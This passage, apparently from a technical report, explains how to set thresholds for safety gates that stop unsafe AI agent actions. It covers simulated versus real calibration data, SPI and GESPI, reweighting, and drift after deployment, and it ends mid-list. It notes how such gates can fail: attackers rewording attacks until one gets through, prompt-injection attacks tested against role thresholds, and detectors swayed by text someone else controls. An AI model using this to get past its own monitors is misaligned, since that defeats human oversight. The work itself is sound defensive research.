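### Reassuring results without new evidence

With a 1% limit and only 12 unsafe examples, the conformal rule stops every action, which makes the shortage obvious. If the developer adds 987 simulated scores, the rule produces an ordinary threshold and the gate starts allowing actions. The gate's output doesn't show that only 12 of the 999 scores are real.

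Generating more scores also makes the result look more precise. The next table uses the optimistic simulation again, with a 5% limit and no real scores. Each range contains the middle 90% of results across possible calibration sets.

| Simulated scores | Miss rate on simulated actions | Miss rate on real actions |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.3% to 15% | 6% to 36% |
| 99 | 2% to 9% | 15% to 29% |
| 999 | 3.9% to 6.2% | 20% to 24% |
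| 9,999 | 4.6% to 5.4% | 22% to 23% |

Simulating more scores narrows the spread in both columns, but the miss rate on real actions settles near 22%. With 19 simulated scores, the developer has about a 3% chance of getting a threshold that meets the 5% limit on real actions. With 99 or more, the chance is practically zero. The ranges in the middle column follow the Beta distribution from the previous section. Ramos and colleagues describe a change in the new cases as a mapping from each value of that distribution to a different coverage rate, and adding calibration scores does not change the mapping.

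A test on fresh data from the same simulator does not reveal the problem either. If the developer generates another 1,000 unsafe actions, the gate will miss about 50 of them, giving a 95% confidence interval for the miss rate of roughly 4% to 7%. The calibration and test scores are exchangeable, so the guarantee holds for simulated actions. Randomly splitting one synthetic dataset into calibration and test parts has the same limitation. The tests of the flight monitor and the passport system were both of this kind.

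### The class that needs padding

Simulation usually affects the unsafe class most, because real unsafe examples are scarce. A developer with thousands of safe actions and 20 unsafe ones can set the safe threshold from real data and add simulated scores only to the unsafe class. This preserves the guaranteed limit on false alarms but not the one on misses.

The same thing happens across kinds of unsafe action. Suppose a developer adds simulated scores to bring each kind of action up to 200 examples, and the real and simulated distributions are those of the original example. With a 5% limit, the true miss rates are approximately as follows.

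| Real examples | Simulated examples | True miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 50 | 7% |
| 100 | 100 | 9% |
| 10 | 190 | 21% |

All three kinds have the same nominal limit and the same number of calibration scores, but the rarest has about three times the miss rate of the most common. Because unsafe actions are rare, such a failure would barely change the overall error rate.

Simulated attacks are probably more often too easy to detect than too hard. Developers generate attacks they can think of and have probably trained the detector on similar ones, while real attackers look for attacks it does not recognize. Anthropic's auto mode missed a much smaller share of generated attacks than of real dangerous actions, which is consistent with this, although the two sets also differed in subject.

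### Measured coverage on spacecraft images

Two studies of spacecraft navigation measured the effect of calibrating on synthetic cases and testing on real ones. This section relies on mathematical arguments, rather than measured miss rates, for scores drawn from an assumed distribution, reused scores, and attacks written by language models.

A spacecraft that approaches a satellite has to estimate the satellite's position and orientation from camera images. Very few labelled photographs from orbit exist, so developers train and calibrate on computer-generated images. The SPEED+ dataset has about 60,000 such images of a satellite called Tango. It also has laboratory photographs of a physical model of Tango, with 6,740 in soft light, like sunlight reflected from the Earth, and 2,791 in harsh, direct light.

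*Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada, 2026) used a neural network that locates 11 known points on the satellite. The nonconformity score multiplies each point's error in the image by the network's confidence and takes the largest result. The prediction set contains every position and orientation that puts all 11 points close enough to their predicted locations.

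The researchers calibrated once on synthetic images and once on "translated" ones, which an image-editing model had made to look like real photographs. The translation kept the satellite's shape and position, so the original labels still applied. The table shows how often the prediction sets for real photographs contained the truth. The translated results are for CycleGAN, one of two editing models that performed almost equally well.

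| Target coverage | Soft light, synthetic | Soft light, translated | Harsh light, synthetic | Harsh light, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 96.6% | 94.5% | 96.8% | 93.7% |
| 90% | 80.4% | 93.6% | 66.0% | 92.9% |
| 80% | 31.2% | 92.8% | 10.6% | 91.3% |
| 70% | 10.4% | 92.1% | 1.5% | 87.9% |

Synthetic calibration met the 95% target but fell far short of the 90% target. Only 5% of synthetic scores lie between the thresholds for those two targets, compared with about 31% of scores for photographs in harsh light. A developer who tested only the 95% target could have concluded that synthetic calibration was safe.

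Some failures were visible because the prediction set was empty, meaning that no position and orientation fitted all 11 points. But at the 90% target, 8.0% of photographs in soft light and 18.1% in harsh light had a set that looked normal but excluded the true position and orientation. With translated images, the rate of such failures was at most 3.3% for targets of 70% to 90%.

Translation required no labelled photographs, but the test conditions were favourable because the editing models learned from unlabelled photographs taken in the same conditions as the test images, and apparently from the test images themselves. The prediction sets also became much larger. In the paper's examples for the 90% target, the median radius of the region around each point grew from about 11 pixels to between 86 and 111. Chenni and colleagues say the method has no formal guarantee, because nobody can measure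 the remaining difference between the score distributions without labelled real images.

Dolgov (2026), in *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, found much larger losses of coverage on the same photographs with a simpler network, which estimates position and orientation directly. In one version, Dolgov trained only the final layers on synthetic images and left the rest as trained on ordinary photographs. In another, Dolgov also trained the last stage of the main network on synthetic images. Each version was calibrated on 1,000 new synthetic images with a 90% coverage target. The prediction set is a range of orientations around the estimate. The next table shows its coverage over three training runs, with and without random changes to brightness, blur and glare in the training images.

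| Network | New synthetic images | Soft light | Harsh light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final layers trained | 89% to 90% | 64% to 71% | 53% to 59% |
| Final layers trained, varied images | 89% to 91% | 75% to 76% | 70% to 71% |
| Last stage also trained | 89% to 90% | 21% to 27% | 9% to 13% |
| Last stage also trained, varied images | 91% | 33% to 38% | 13% to 15% |

Every version passed the test on new synthetic images. The networks with the lowest coverage on photographs were also the most accurate. Training the last stage without varied images reduced the average orientation error from 59 to 18 degrees on synthetic images, but only from 114 to 88 degrees on photographs in harsh light. Because the threshold depends on the synthetic errors, the prediction sets shrank much more than the errors on photographs did. A gate could have the same problem if its developer trained the detector on attacks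 from one generator and calibrated it on more attacks from that generator.

The less accurate networks had higher coverage because their prediction sets included about half of all orientations, which makes the sets useless for navigation. The last-stage network without varied images would need sets that include about 78% of all orientations to reach 90% coverage in harsh light.

Changes meant to make simulated data more realistic are guesses about how the simulation is wrong. Dolgov intended the varied training images to prepare the network for harsh light. When the last stage was trained, these images consistently reduced the orientation error in soft light, but their effect in harsh light was too small to distinguish from differences between training runs.

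Adjusting the last-stage networks to unlabelled photographs reduced their errors, but the threshold still came from synthetic images, and coverage reached only 24% to 40% in soft light and 11% to 20% in harsh light.

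## Using simulated data while keeping a guarantee

Simulated scores can help set a threshold without removing its guarantee, provided that real scores limit how far the simulated ones can move it. Bashari and colleagues built synthetic-powered predictive inference (SPI) on this idea. It suits a developer who has a few real calibration cases and many synthetic ones.

### Windows, a map and a threshold

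Suppose there are m real calibration cases and N synthetic ones, each with a nonconformity score for its true label. A trial label for the new case adds one more real score, which makes m + 1. SPI then takes three steps:

1. For each rank r among the m + 1 real scores, find a window in the sorted list of synthetic scores. The window covers the positions where the r-th smallest real score would probably fall if real and synthetic scores had the same distribution.
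2. Find the new score's rank among the real scores and look up the window for that rank. If the new score lies inside the window, replace it with the nearest synthetic score at or below it. If it lies outside, replace it with the synthetic score at the nearer end of the window.
3. Keep the trial label if the replacement is no higher than the k-th smallest synthetic score, where k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

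The windows require only counting. If the two distributions were the same, every way of interleaving the two sorted lists would be equally likely, so the r-th smallest real score would fall at position t with probability

C(t + r − 2, r − 1) × C(N + m − t − r + 2, m − r + 1) / C(N + m + 1, m + 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A parameter β sets the width of the windows, each of which leaves out a probability of at most β/2 at either end. The table gives approximate windows for the four highest ranks with 15 real calibration cases, 1,000 synthetic ones and β = 0.4.

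| Rank among the 16 real scores | Window starts at position | Window ends at position |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 683 | 854 |
| 14 | 752 | 904 |
| 15 | 825 | 949 |
| 16 (highest) | 905 | 988 |

For 90% coverage, k is 901. If the new score has rank 13 or lower, its replacement lies below position 901 and the method keeps the label. If it has rank 16, its replacement lies above position 901 and the method removes the label. The synthetic scores affect the result only at ranks 14 and 15.

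The whole procedure therefore reduces to one threshold:

threshold = max(min(Q, S_high), S_low).

The synthetic threshold, Q, is the synthetic score at position k + 1, which is the 902nd smallest in the example. S_high is the largest real calibration score whose window starts at or below k, and S_low is the largest whose window ends at or below k. In the example, S_high is the 15th smallest of the 15 real scores and S_low is the 13th. The method uses Q if it lies between S_low and S_high, and otherwise uses whichever of the two is closer to Q.

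Suppose the 15 real cases are unsafe actions, and their 13th and 15th smallest nonconformity scores for the label "unsafe" are 0.55 and 0.70. The gate stops every action that keeps this label.

| Synthetic threshold | Final threshold | Gate stops risk scores of at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

### Two theorems about coverage

The first theorem concerns synthetic data that resemble the real data. If the real cases are exchangeable and the synthetic scores are independent draws from a continuous distribution, then

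1 − α − β − ε ≤ P(Y ∈ C(X)) ≤ 1 − α + β + ε + 1/(N + 1).

Here ε measures the mismatch between real and synthetic scores. For each rank in a sample of m + 1 scores, the score with that rank has a real and a synthetic distribution, and ε is the average total variation distance between the two across ranks. It is zero when real and synthetic scores have the same distribution.

At β = 0.4, the value Bashari and colleagues used, this theorem guarantees only 50% coverage for a 90% target, even with perfect synthetic data, because the proof counts every real score outside its window as a possible error. But with 15 real cases and a large, perfect synthetic set, actual coverage would be about 89% for a 90% target and 96.5% for a 95% target.

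The second theorem holds for any synthetic data. Coverage is at least

(number of ranks whose window ends at or below k) / (m + 1)

and at most the same fraction with "starts" in place of "ends". In the example, coverage is between 13/16 (81.25%) and 15/16 (93.75%). The proof is the rank argument again. The new score is equally likely to have any of the 16 ranks, and its replacement always lies inside the window for its rank. The positions of the windows depend only on m, N and β, so bad synthetic scores cannot move them.

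A developer can adjust the synthetic scores after looking at the real calibration scores. Bashari and colleagues suggest stretching and shifting the synthetic scores to fit the real ones, or keeping only the groups of synthetic cases whose scores look most like the real ones. The second theorem still holds if the developer decides in advance how many synthetic cases to keep.

Plain mixing has no such minimum, because it does not tie the rank of a real score to a range of positions. If a developer pools 15 real scores with 1,000 synthetic scores close to zero, the threshold for 90% coverage is the 915th smallest of the 1,015 scores. That threshold is close to zero, so the prediction sets could omit the true label almost every time. With the same data, SPI would use the 13th smallest real score.

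A smaller β tightens the bound in the first theorem but widens the windows, which lowers the minimum in the second theorem. Because that minimum depends only on the sample sizes, α, and β, the developer can compute it before calibrating and choose β accordingly.

### What the real cases still limit

With 15 real cases, the minimum coverage SPI can guarantee is always a whole number of sixteenths. The highest value below 100% is 15/16, or 93.75%, so SPI can guarantee 95% coverage only by keeping every label. The same reasoning applies to any sample size, so SPI needs the same minimum number of real examples as ordinary conformal prediction for a given coverage level.

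With 15 real unsafe actions for calibration and a 5% target miss rate, SPI stops every action that scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring of the 15. The synthetic scores can only make it stop more actions. Its worst-case miss rate is 1/16, or 6.25%, a limit the developer could get from the 15 real actions alone.

With a 10% target, the synthetic scores can make the gate more lenient. The ordinary rule would set the threshold at the lowest real risk score, with an average miss rate of 6.25%. SPI can raise the threshold as far as the third-lowest real score, which reduces false alarms but allows a worst-case miss rate of 3/16, or 18.75%. A developer who would accept that rate could also use the third-lowest score directly, but SPI will probably have a lower miss rate if the synthetic data are good.

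### Photographs with generated counterparts

Bashari and colleagues tested the method on 30 classes from ImageNet. They generated synthetic photographs of each class with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and scored real and synthetic photographs with the same classifier. To get coverage within each class, they ran SPI separately for each one, using its 15 real and 1,000 synthetic photographs. (If a class has no synthetic cases, their method uses the whole synthetic set.) They repeated the test with 100 random draws of the data. The table shows the paper's per-class results averaged over the 30 classes.

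| Target | Calibration data | Average coverage | Lowest coverage in any class | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | real only | 100% | 100% | 30 |
| 95% | synthetic only | 86.4% | 0.6% | 2.9 |
| 95% | both, with SPI | 95.7% | 93.6% | 4.5 |
| 90% | real only | 93.9% | 93.2% | 4.3 |
| 90% | synthetic only | 80.0% | 0.2% | 2.2 |
| 90% | both, with SPI | 87.0% | 80.4% | 2.9 |

Most of SPI's apparent gain at the 95% target comes from accepting a guarantee of 93.75%. Its prediction sets have 4.5 labels, compared with 30 for ordinary calibration, but ordinary calibration produces 30 only because 15 real cases are too few for a 95% guarantee. At the 90% target, ordinary calibration uses the highest of the 15 real scores, which gives 93.9% coverage with 4.3 labels and no synthetic data.

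At the 90% target, the sets shrank from 4.3 labels to 2.9, but coverage was below 90% in 23 of the 30 classes. This is within the second theorem's limits, which do not guarantee that every class reaches the target.

The clearer benefit is that coverage varies less from one calibration set to another, which matters to a developer who calibrates only once. For photographs of cigarette lighters, where the synthetic scores matched the real ones well, SPI's coverage at the 95% target had a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points across the 100 draws, compared with about 6 when the threshold was the highest of the 15 real scores. Bad synthetic data can make coverage vary more. For Siberian huskies at the 90% target, SPI's coverage averaged 80.4% with a standard deviation of about 11 points, while ordinary calibration averaged 94.1% with a standard deviation of about 6.

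The quality of the synthetic data was also hard to predict. For lighters, calibrating on Stable Diffusion images alone gave 95.2% coverage at a 95% target, but images from another generator, FLUX, gave 67.0%. For papillon dogs, Stable Diffusion gave 83.6% and FLUX gave 99.9%.

### Borrowing real cases from elsewhere

The "synthetic" data can also be real data from another source. In a second test, Bashari and colleagues used photographs from 100 other ImageNet classes, with 15 from each. At a 98% target, calibrating on 15 real cases alone again left all 30 labels in every set. SPI reduced the set size to 6.6 labels with all 100 borrowed classes, and to 5.4 with only the 20 whose scores were closest to those of the class in question. Average coverage with the 20 classes was 98.1%, although the guaranteed minimum was still 93.75%.

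A gate could borrow data from other kinds of unsafe action in the same way. Clustering also borrows data across classes, but it guarantees coverage only for the cluster as a whole, while SPI guarantees a minimum level of coverage for each class.

In the tabular test, a model predicted people's use of medical care using data from a large American survey. The researchers trained the model on one panel of respondents, treated the next panel as synthetic data and calibrated for the third, with 15 real cases in each age group. At a 90% target, SPI's coverage was close to 90% and varied less than with real cases alone. Calibrating on the second panel alone also gave coverage close to the target. This was an easy test, because successive panels of one survey resemble each other far more than generated attacks are likely to resemble real ones.

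### A limit with a stated allowance

An overlapping team generalized the idea. Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, describe a method called GESPI that treats the calibration procedure as a black box and runs it three times. For a gate, the three runs give these thresholds:

- one from the real cases, with an error limit of α
- one from the real cases, with a looser limit of α + ε
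- one from the real and synthetic cases pooled together, with a limit of α

The developer chooses the allowance ε, and GESPI uses the middle threshold of the three. However bad the synthetic data are, this threshold lies between the two real thresholds, so the error rate is at most α + ε. This is easier to apply than SPI's windows because the developer states the worst case directly. According to the paper, a method must relax the limit to have any chance of benefiting from synthetic data of unknown quality.

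The paper suggests setting ε to, for example, 0.2 or 0.5 times α. If α is 5%, the worst-case limits are 6% and 7.5%. These require at least 16 and 13 real examples, compared with 19 for a 5% limit. With fewer real examples than the limit requires, both real thresholds are infinite and the gate stops everything, however many synthetic cases the developer adds.

On the same 30 image classes, with α at 5% and ε at 2%, GESPI performed about as well as SPI. It did better with fewer synthetic cases, because it pools them with the real ones. For magpies, calibrating on real photographs alone at the looser limit gave coverage as low as 60% in some draws, while GESPI's coverage stayed close to 95%. Synthetic images of huskies looked convincing to the researchers but helped little with calibration.

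GESPI also applies to errors other than a missing label. One test used AlphaFold2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, and withheld the parts of each prediction that were likely to be wrong. The test used 10 real proteins for calibration and up to 1,000 related proteins as synthetic data, for which AlphaFold2 estimated its own errors. For one protein, calibrating on only the real proteins withheld the entire prediction. GESPI withheld 85.6% of it and had an error rate of about 7%, above the 5% target but below the worst-case limit of 10%.

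Bashari, Lee and colleagues also suggest testing whether the real and synthetic error rates differ significantly and ignoring the synthetic data if they do. With 15 real cases, this test can detect only large differences, so the allowance is still needed.

*Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) instead relies on exchangeability between whole tasks. Applying this to a gate would presumably require both real and synthetic data from each of several earlier detection problems comparable to the new one, which few developers are likely to have.

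### Reweighting when the difference is known

If a developer knows exactly how the synthetic cases differ from real ones, weights can correct for it. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, developed this method for cases where the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels does not. Each calibration case gets a weight w equal to the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common its input is in deployment than in the calibration data. The p-value for a trial label y then becomes

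p(y) = (w_new + total weight of calibration cases with scores ≥ s(x, y)) / (w_new + total weight of all calibration cases).

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

Suppose a developer generates 100 unsafe actions, 80 that leak data and 20 that delete files, but real unsafe actions are 40% leaks and 60% deletions. Within each kind, the synthetic actions have the same distribution as real ones. Each leak gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 and each deletion gets 0.6/0.2 = 3, so the weights total 100. A new deletion also has weight 3, so its p-value is at least 3/103, or 2.9%. The gate can therefore remove the label "unsafe" at α = 0.05 but not at 0.01, even with 100 calibration cases.

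*Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) points out that weighting reduces the effective sample size and makes coverage more variable. A common estimate of the effective size is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example this is 10,000/200, so the 100 synthetic actions are equivalent to about 50 unweighted ones.

Weights cannot make up for cases the generator never produces. *KMM-CP* (2026) restates the condition that any input possible in deployment must also be possible in the calibration data. If the developer had generated only leaks, weighting them could not make them represent deletions.

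The developer also rarely knows the ratio. A model can learn it by comparing synthetic inputs with unlabelled real ones, but the guarantee then depends on the model's accuracy. If one action in 1,000 is unsafe, a log of 10,000 unlabelled actions contains only about ten unsafe ones, so the estimate would be least reliable for unsafe actions, which matter most.

### Allowing for a stated mismatch

Another option is to assume a limit on how far real scores can differ from simulated ones, without assuming how they differ. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) widens the prediction sets enough to maintain coverage under any new distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration distribution. The distance is an f-divergence, a family of measures that includes total variation.

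*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (2023) shows that the correction for total variation is simple. Apart from a small adjustment for sample size, the developer only has to subtract d, the largest mismatch to allow for, from the error limit before calibrating. To keep misses below 5% with a mismatch of up to 0.03, the developer would aim for 2% on the simulated scores.

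The method becomes useless when d is larger than the error limit. In the earlier example d was about 0.24, so the gate would have to stop everything to guarantee a 5% limit. That example didn't need this much caution, since a threshold set for a 0.1% miss rate on the simulated scores had a true miss rate of 4.2%. But the developer could not have known this from the simulation.

Other measures of distance can be less demanding. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies robust thresholds to planning safe movements in changed surroundings. It also describes a version based on the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, which allows every score to move by a small amount and a small share of them to move anywhere. *Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) separates changes in the inputs from changes in the relation between inputs and labels. A developer can correct for the first kind with weights and keep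 the worst-case margin for only the second, which makes the prediction sets smaller.

All of these guarantees depend on the stated distance d. Cauchois and colleagues call estimating the future shift an essential part of their method, and prove that their estimators become accurate as the amount of data grows. With only a few real unsafe actions, such an estimate is too noisy to rely on. The developer then has to choose d largely by judgment, and should report it with the resulting limit.

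### Simulating before calibration

A developer can avoid all these assumptions by using simulation only for decisions made before calibration, and calibrating only on real cases. Mistakes in the simulation may then make the gate less useful, but they cannot break its guarantee.

The most obvious use of simulated data is to train the detector. Suppose a developer has 40 real unsafe actions. If half go into training, 20 remain for calibration, and the threshold for a 5% limit is the lowest of their risk scores. If the developer trains on synthetic attacks instead, all 40 are available for calibration and the threshold is the second-lowest score, so the gate will probably stop fewer safe actions, unless training on synthetic attacks makes the detector much worse.

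Synthetic attacks can also help a developer choose between detectors and decide which kinds of action need their own threshold. For example, if the detector gives low risk scores to most synthetic attempts to delete backups, a pooled threshold might miss many real ones, so the developer knows to look for real examples of that kind. The developer must not use the real calibration cases to make these choices.

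Before collecting more real examples, a developer can also use simulated scores to estimate how many false alarms the extra examples would prevent, as in the earlier comparison of 38 and 39 examples. If the real scores separate the classes less well than the simulated ones, the gate will stop more safe actions than planned, but its average miss rate will still be within the limit.

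## Changes after deployment and checks on real data

A limit calibrated on real cases can still fail later if the actions, the attackers or the detector change. A change in prevalence alone doesn't affect a limit within one class, but the limit can fail if different unsafe actions arrive or the same ones get different scores.

### New actions, new attackers and new models

Suppose a gate misses 5% of the unsafe actions it was calibrated for, and the developer then gives the agent a tool that moves money. The detector was not trained on unsafe transfers and scores most of them low, so the gate misses 60% of them. If transfers make up 10% of unsafe actions, the overall miss rate rises to 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60%, or 10.5%. The miss rate measured on the calibration set stays at 5% because that set contains no transfers.

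New conditions don't always cause a failure. Rahman and colleagues calibrated their role thresholds on three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks and used them unchanged on the fourth, which has different tools. Violations among target fields stayed within a 2% limit in all 24 combinations of model and task group. Their detectors mostly look for text that the agent has copied from an untrusted source, so the researchers also tested attacks that leave no exact text to copy. To imitate a rival defence, they applied a fixed threshold set on the ordinary attacks. It allowed violations in 4.8% of target fields on average and 60% in the worst case. Role thresholds recalibrated on labelled examples of the new attacks kept violations to 0.04%, but the gate also changed or blocked 84% of harmless fields.

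Attackers can also adapt to the gate by trying different wordings until one gets through. If each of ten wordings had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass about 40% of the time. Wordings of the same attack are similar, so the real figure would probably be lower, but it would still exceed 5%. Agents adapt too. Anthropic says Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed after auto mode blocks an action, so the gate changes the mix of actions that reach it.

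An update to the detector invalidates the old threshold. Suppose a new version ranks actions exactly as before but gives each one a score 0.1 lower. It separates safe from unsafe actions equally well, but with the old threshold the gate will miss more unsafe actions. The paper *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) studied classifiers that read embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents text. These classifiers failed once the embeddings had drifted by about 1% to 2%, and their confidence no longer showed which answers were wrong. The researchers created this drift artificially and expect real updates to do more damage. They recommend tying each safety classifier to one version of the model and retraining it after every update.

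An update to the agent can matter even if the detector stays the same, because a new model may write different commands for the same task.

### Labels only for the actions that the gate stops

A developer who recalibrates regularly can make the gate worse each time if the new labels come only from actions that it stopped.

Suppose 100 unsafe actions reach a gate each month, with risk scores evenly spaced from 0.01 to 1.00. A real detector would score most of them higher, but even spacing makes the counting easy. In the first month, reviewers label every action. For a 5% limit, the threshold is the fifth-lowest unsafe score, 0.05, and the gate misses the four actions below it. After that, reviewers see only the actions the gate stops, and the developer recalibrates each month on the previous month's labels.

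| Calibration | Labelled unsafe actions | New threshold | Missed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 0.05 | 4 |
| Second | 96 | 0.08 | 7 |
| Third | 93 | 0.11 | 10 |
| Fourth | 90 | 0.14 | 13 |

The developer's records show no problem because actions that the gate missed earlier never enter the list of labelled actions. At each recalibration, the new threshold misses only three of the actions on that list, or about 3%.

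Labels for safe cases can have a similar bias. Bista and colleagues point out that confirmed legitimate emails come from mail that the filter cleared automatically, from analysts' reviews or from customers, and that none of these is a random sample. If most come from automatically cleared mail, their scores are too low, which makes the threshold too low and causes more false alarms than the limit allows. They suggest matching the calibration set to new mail on known features, such as the share of emails with full headers, but this can't correct for unrecorded differences.

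For a gate, the developer can remedy this by labeling a random sample of all actions, including allowed ones. This takes many labels because few allowed actions are unsafe. In the earlier example, 0.11% of them were, so a sample of 1,000 allowed actions would contain about one unsafe action. The developer can sample more heavily just below the threshold and reweight the results, provided that every allowed action has some chance of being selected.

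A two-stage gate has a related problem, because the second stage receives only the actions that the first flags. If the first stage is frozen, the developer can calibrate the second on labelled cases that the first flagged. *Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules* (2026) covers the harder situation where the selection rule depends on the order of earlier cases.

### From photographs to drawings

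Three studies from 2026 measured how class coverage changes when new data differ from the calibration data, and examined which repairs work. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (Sharma and Dutta, 2026) tested CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. These vision-language models classify an image by comparing it with written class names, without training on labelled examples of those classes. Sharma and Dutta calibrated each model on half of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, with a 90% coverage target, and tested it on about 50 drawings of each of the same 1,000 classes.

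With a single threshold, overall coverage on the drawings was about 86% for all three models, but 10% to 12% of the classes had coverage below 70%. With 50 drawings per class, almost no class would fall that low by chance if its true coverage were 90%. In the worst classes, the prediction sets never contained the right label.

Setting a separate threshold for each class using the photographs raised the lowest coverage of any class from about 20% to between 52% and 55% on new photographs, but left it at zero on drawings. The table gives the results for CLIP on drawings.

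| Method | Information from drawings | Overall coverage | Lowest class | Labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | none | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
| Separate thresholds | none | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
| Clustered thresholds | none | 83.0% | 0% | 29.6 |
| Conf-OT | unlabelled drawings | 89.8% | 0% | 27.9 |
| Separate thresholds, recalibrated | labelled drawings | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

Conf-OT adjusts the scores so that drawings and photographs match better as groups. It restored overall coverage almost to the target but did not improve coverage for the worst class. A developer who monitored only overall coverage would have missed this failure and thought the problem was solved.

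The old thresholds failed because the change from photographs to drawings affected each class differently. The thresholds that classes needed for photographs and for drawings had a rank correlation of only 0.09 to 0.20. Classes with low coverage tended to have low accuracy on drawings, but accuracy on photographs hardly predicted which classes these would be. Letting the model label the drawings itself reduced overall coverage further, to between 61% and 71%, because it mislabelled the classes that most needed a new threshold.

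Recalibrating on labelled drawings helped, but even 15 labels per class raised the lowest class coverage to only about 53%. Part of the remaining shortfall is due to chance, since random variation across 1,000 classes will usually push the lowest coverage down. A gate has far fewer classes, so this effect should be smaller. Larger models classified drawings more accurately, but about a tenth of the classes still had coverage below 70%.

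### Why unlabelled cases are not enough

Unlabelled cases from deployment are easy to collect, but in general a developer cannot set new thresholds from them alone. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* by comparing two situations that produce the same unlabelled data but require different thresholds.

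Suppose a gate's log of 10,000 new actions contains 200 with a score above 0.5, all unsafe, and 300 with a score of 0.1. If the 300 are all safe, a threshold of 0.5 misses no unsafe actions. If 50 of the 300 are unsafe, the same threshold misses 50 of 250 unsafe actions, or 20%.

The log looks identical in both situations, so any rule that uses no new labels must treat them the same way, and more unlabelled actions would not help. To keep the miss rate within 5% in the second situation, the gate may miss at most 12 of the 250 unsafe actions. If nothing in the log distinguishes the 50 unsafe actions from the other 250 with the same score, the gate has to stop at least three quarters of all 300. In the first situation, those stops would be at least 225 false alarms.

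The proof allows any change in the relation between actions and labels. If developers know that only prevalence has changed, they can keep the class thresholds, and if they know how the inputs have changed, they can reweight the calibration data. But they must get this knowledge from a source other than the unlabelled log.

Han and colleagues propose a labelled audit of the new data. It sets each class threshold from new labelled cases so that all the classes meet their targets at once with a stated confidence. With K classes, an error limit α and an allowed failure probability δ, each class needs at least

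n ≥ ln(δ / (2K)) / ln(1 − α)

labelled cases for a finite threshold. With two classes, a 5% limit and 95% confidence, this gives 86 cases per class. With eight classes it gives 113.

These numbers are only enough to make the threshold finite. Bringing every class's threshold within ε of its ideal value takes a number of labels per class proportional to ln(K)/ε², so halving ε takes four times as many labels. Han and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate if it fixes the number of labels per class in advance.

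They also compared one threshold with separate thresholds on six real changes in data. They calibrated both on the old data with a 90% target. NTU contains recordings of people performing 60 actions, and N-UCLA contains similar recordings from a different sensor.

| Change | Overall coverage, one threshold | Lowest class, one threshold | Lowest class, separate thresholds | Labels per set, one and separate |
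|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTU, new people | 88.1% | 69.9% | 77.2% | 3.9, 4.7 |
| NTU, new camera angle | 92.4% | 80.3% | 87.5% | 4.2, 5.2 |
| NTU to N-UCLA | 50.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.7, 0.8 |
| CIFAR-100, degraded images | 83.8% | 38.7% | 66.9% | 2.6, 3.6 |
| Office-Home, clip art to photographs | 98.1% | 19.2% | 86.4% | 1.6, 3.3 |
| DomainNet, sketches to photographs | 97.2% | 45.6% | 61.7% | 4.9, 13.9 |

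Old class thresholds therefore do not always fail as completely as they did on Sharma and Dutta's drawings. In five of the six tests, they raised coverage for the class with the lowest coverage, sometimes by a lot. DomainNet's lowest class also improved, but average coverage in its weakest tenth of classes fell from 87% to 78%. Han and colleagues note that the outcome could not have been predicted from the old thresholds alone.

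A very small set of new labels may not help. In a separate test on recordings of new people, thresholds from 19 new labels per class gave the weakest tenth of classes an average coverage of 75.7%, compared with 79.3% for the old thresholds. The new thresholds matched the old ones at about 42 labels per class. The guarantee still held on average at 19 labels, but with so few, some of the 60 classes were bound to get an unrepresentative sample.

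### The same questions with different scores

A detector's scores can change even when the cases do not. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, calibrated language models on multiple-choice questions that the models answered alone. They then asked the models questions of the same kind after showing them messages in which other agents all gave the same wrong answer. The four main models were small open models from 2024.

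With one threshold for all four models and a 90% target, coverage fell from 90% to 74%. Coverage stayed above 90% when the other agents disagreed or all gave the right answer.

Separate thresholds for each model restored only part of the lost coverage. Coverage for Qwen2.5-7B rose from 34% to 61%. Gemma-2-9B held at 90%, but Mistral-7B reached only 74%. Llama-3.1-8B had seemed unaffected, with 99% coverage under the shared threshold, but only because that threshold was too loose for it. With its own threshold, coverage was 72%. Reweighting by question cannot help, because the questions come from the same distribution in both conditions.

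Hu and Su also tested a rule under which the system acts when one answer remains in the prediction set and refers the question to a person when several remain. They combined the four models' probabilities and looked at questions where the wrong messages had changed the top answer from right to wrong. In 12% of these, only the wrong answer remained in the set, so the system acted on it without review. For a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the figure was 71%.

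Calibrating on answers given under the same pressure restored coverage to 90%. The average prediction set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options, and the system acted without review on only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% when the models answered alone. This fix also requires the developer to anticipate the pressure and collect labelled examples of it.

A gate is exposed to the same problem if its detector reads messages that someone else can influence. Anthropic's auto mode withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier, which removes one such influence.

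### Checking a claimed limit

Suppose a vendor says that its gate misses at most 5% of unsafe actions, and that it calibrated the threshold on 1,000 of them. A buyer can check the claim by asking for five things:

1. The number of real examples in each class, including each kind of unsafe action for which the vendor claims a separate limit.
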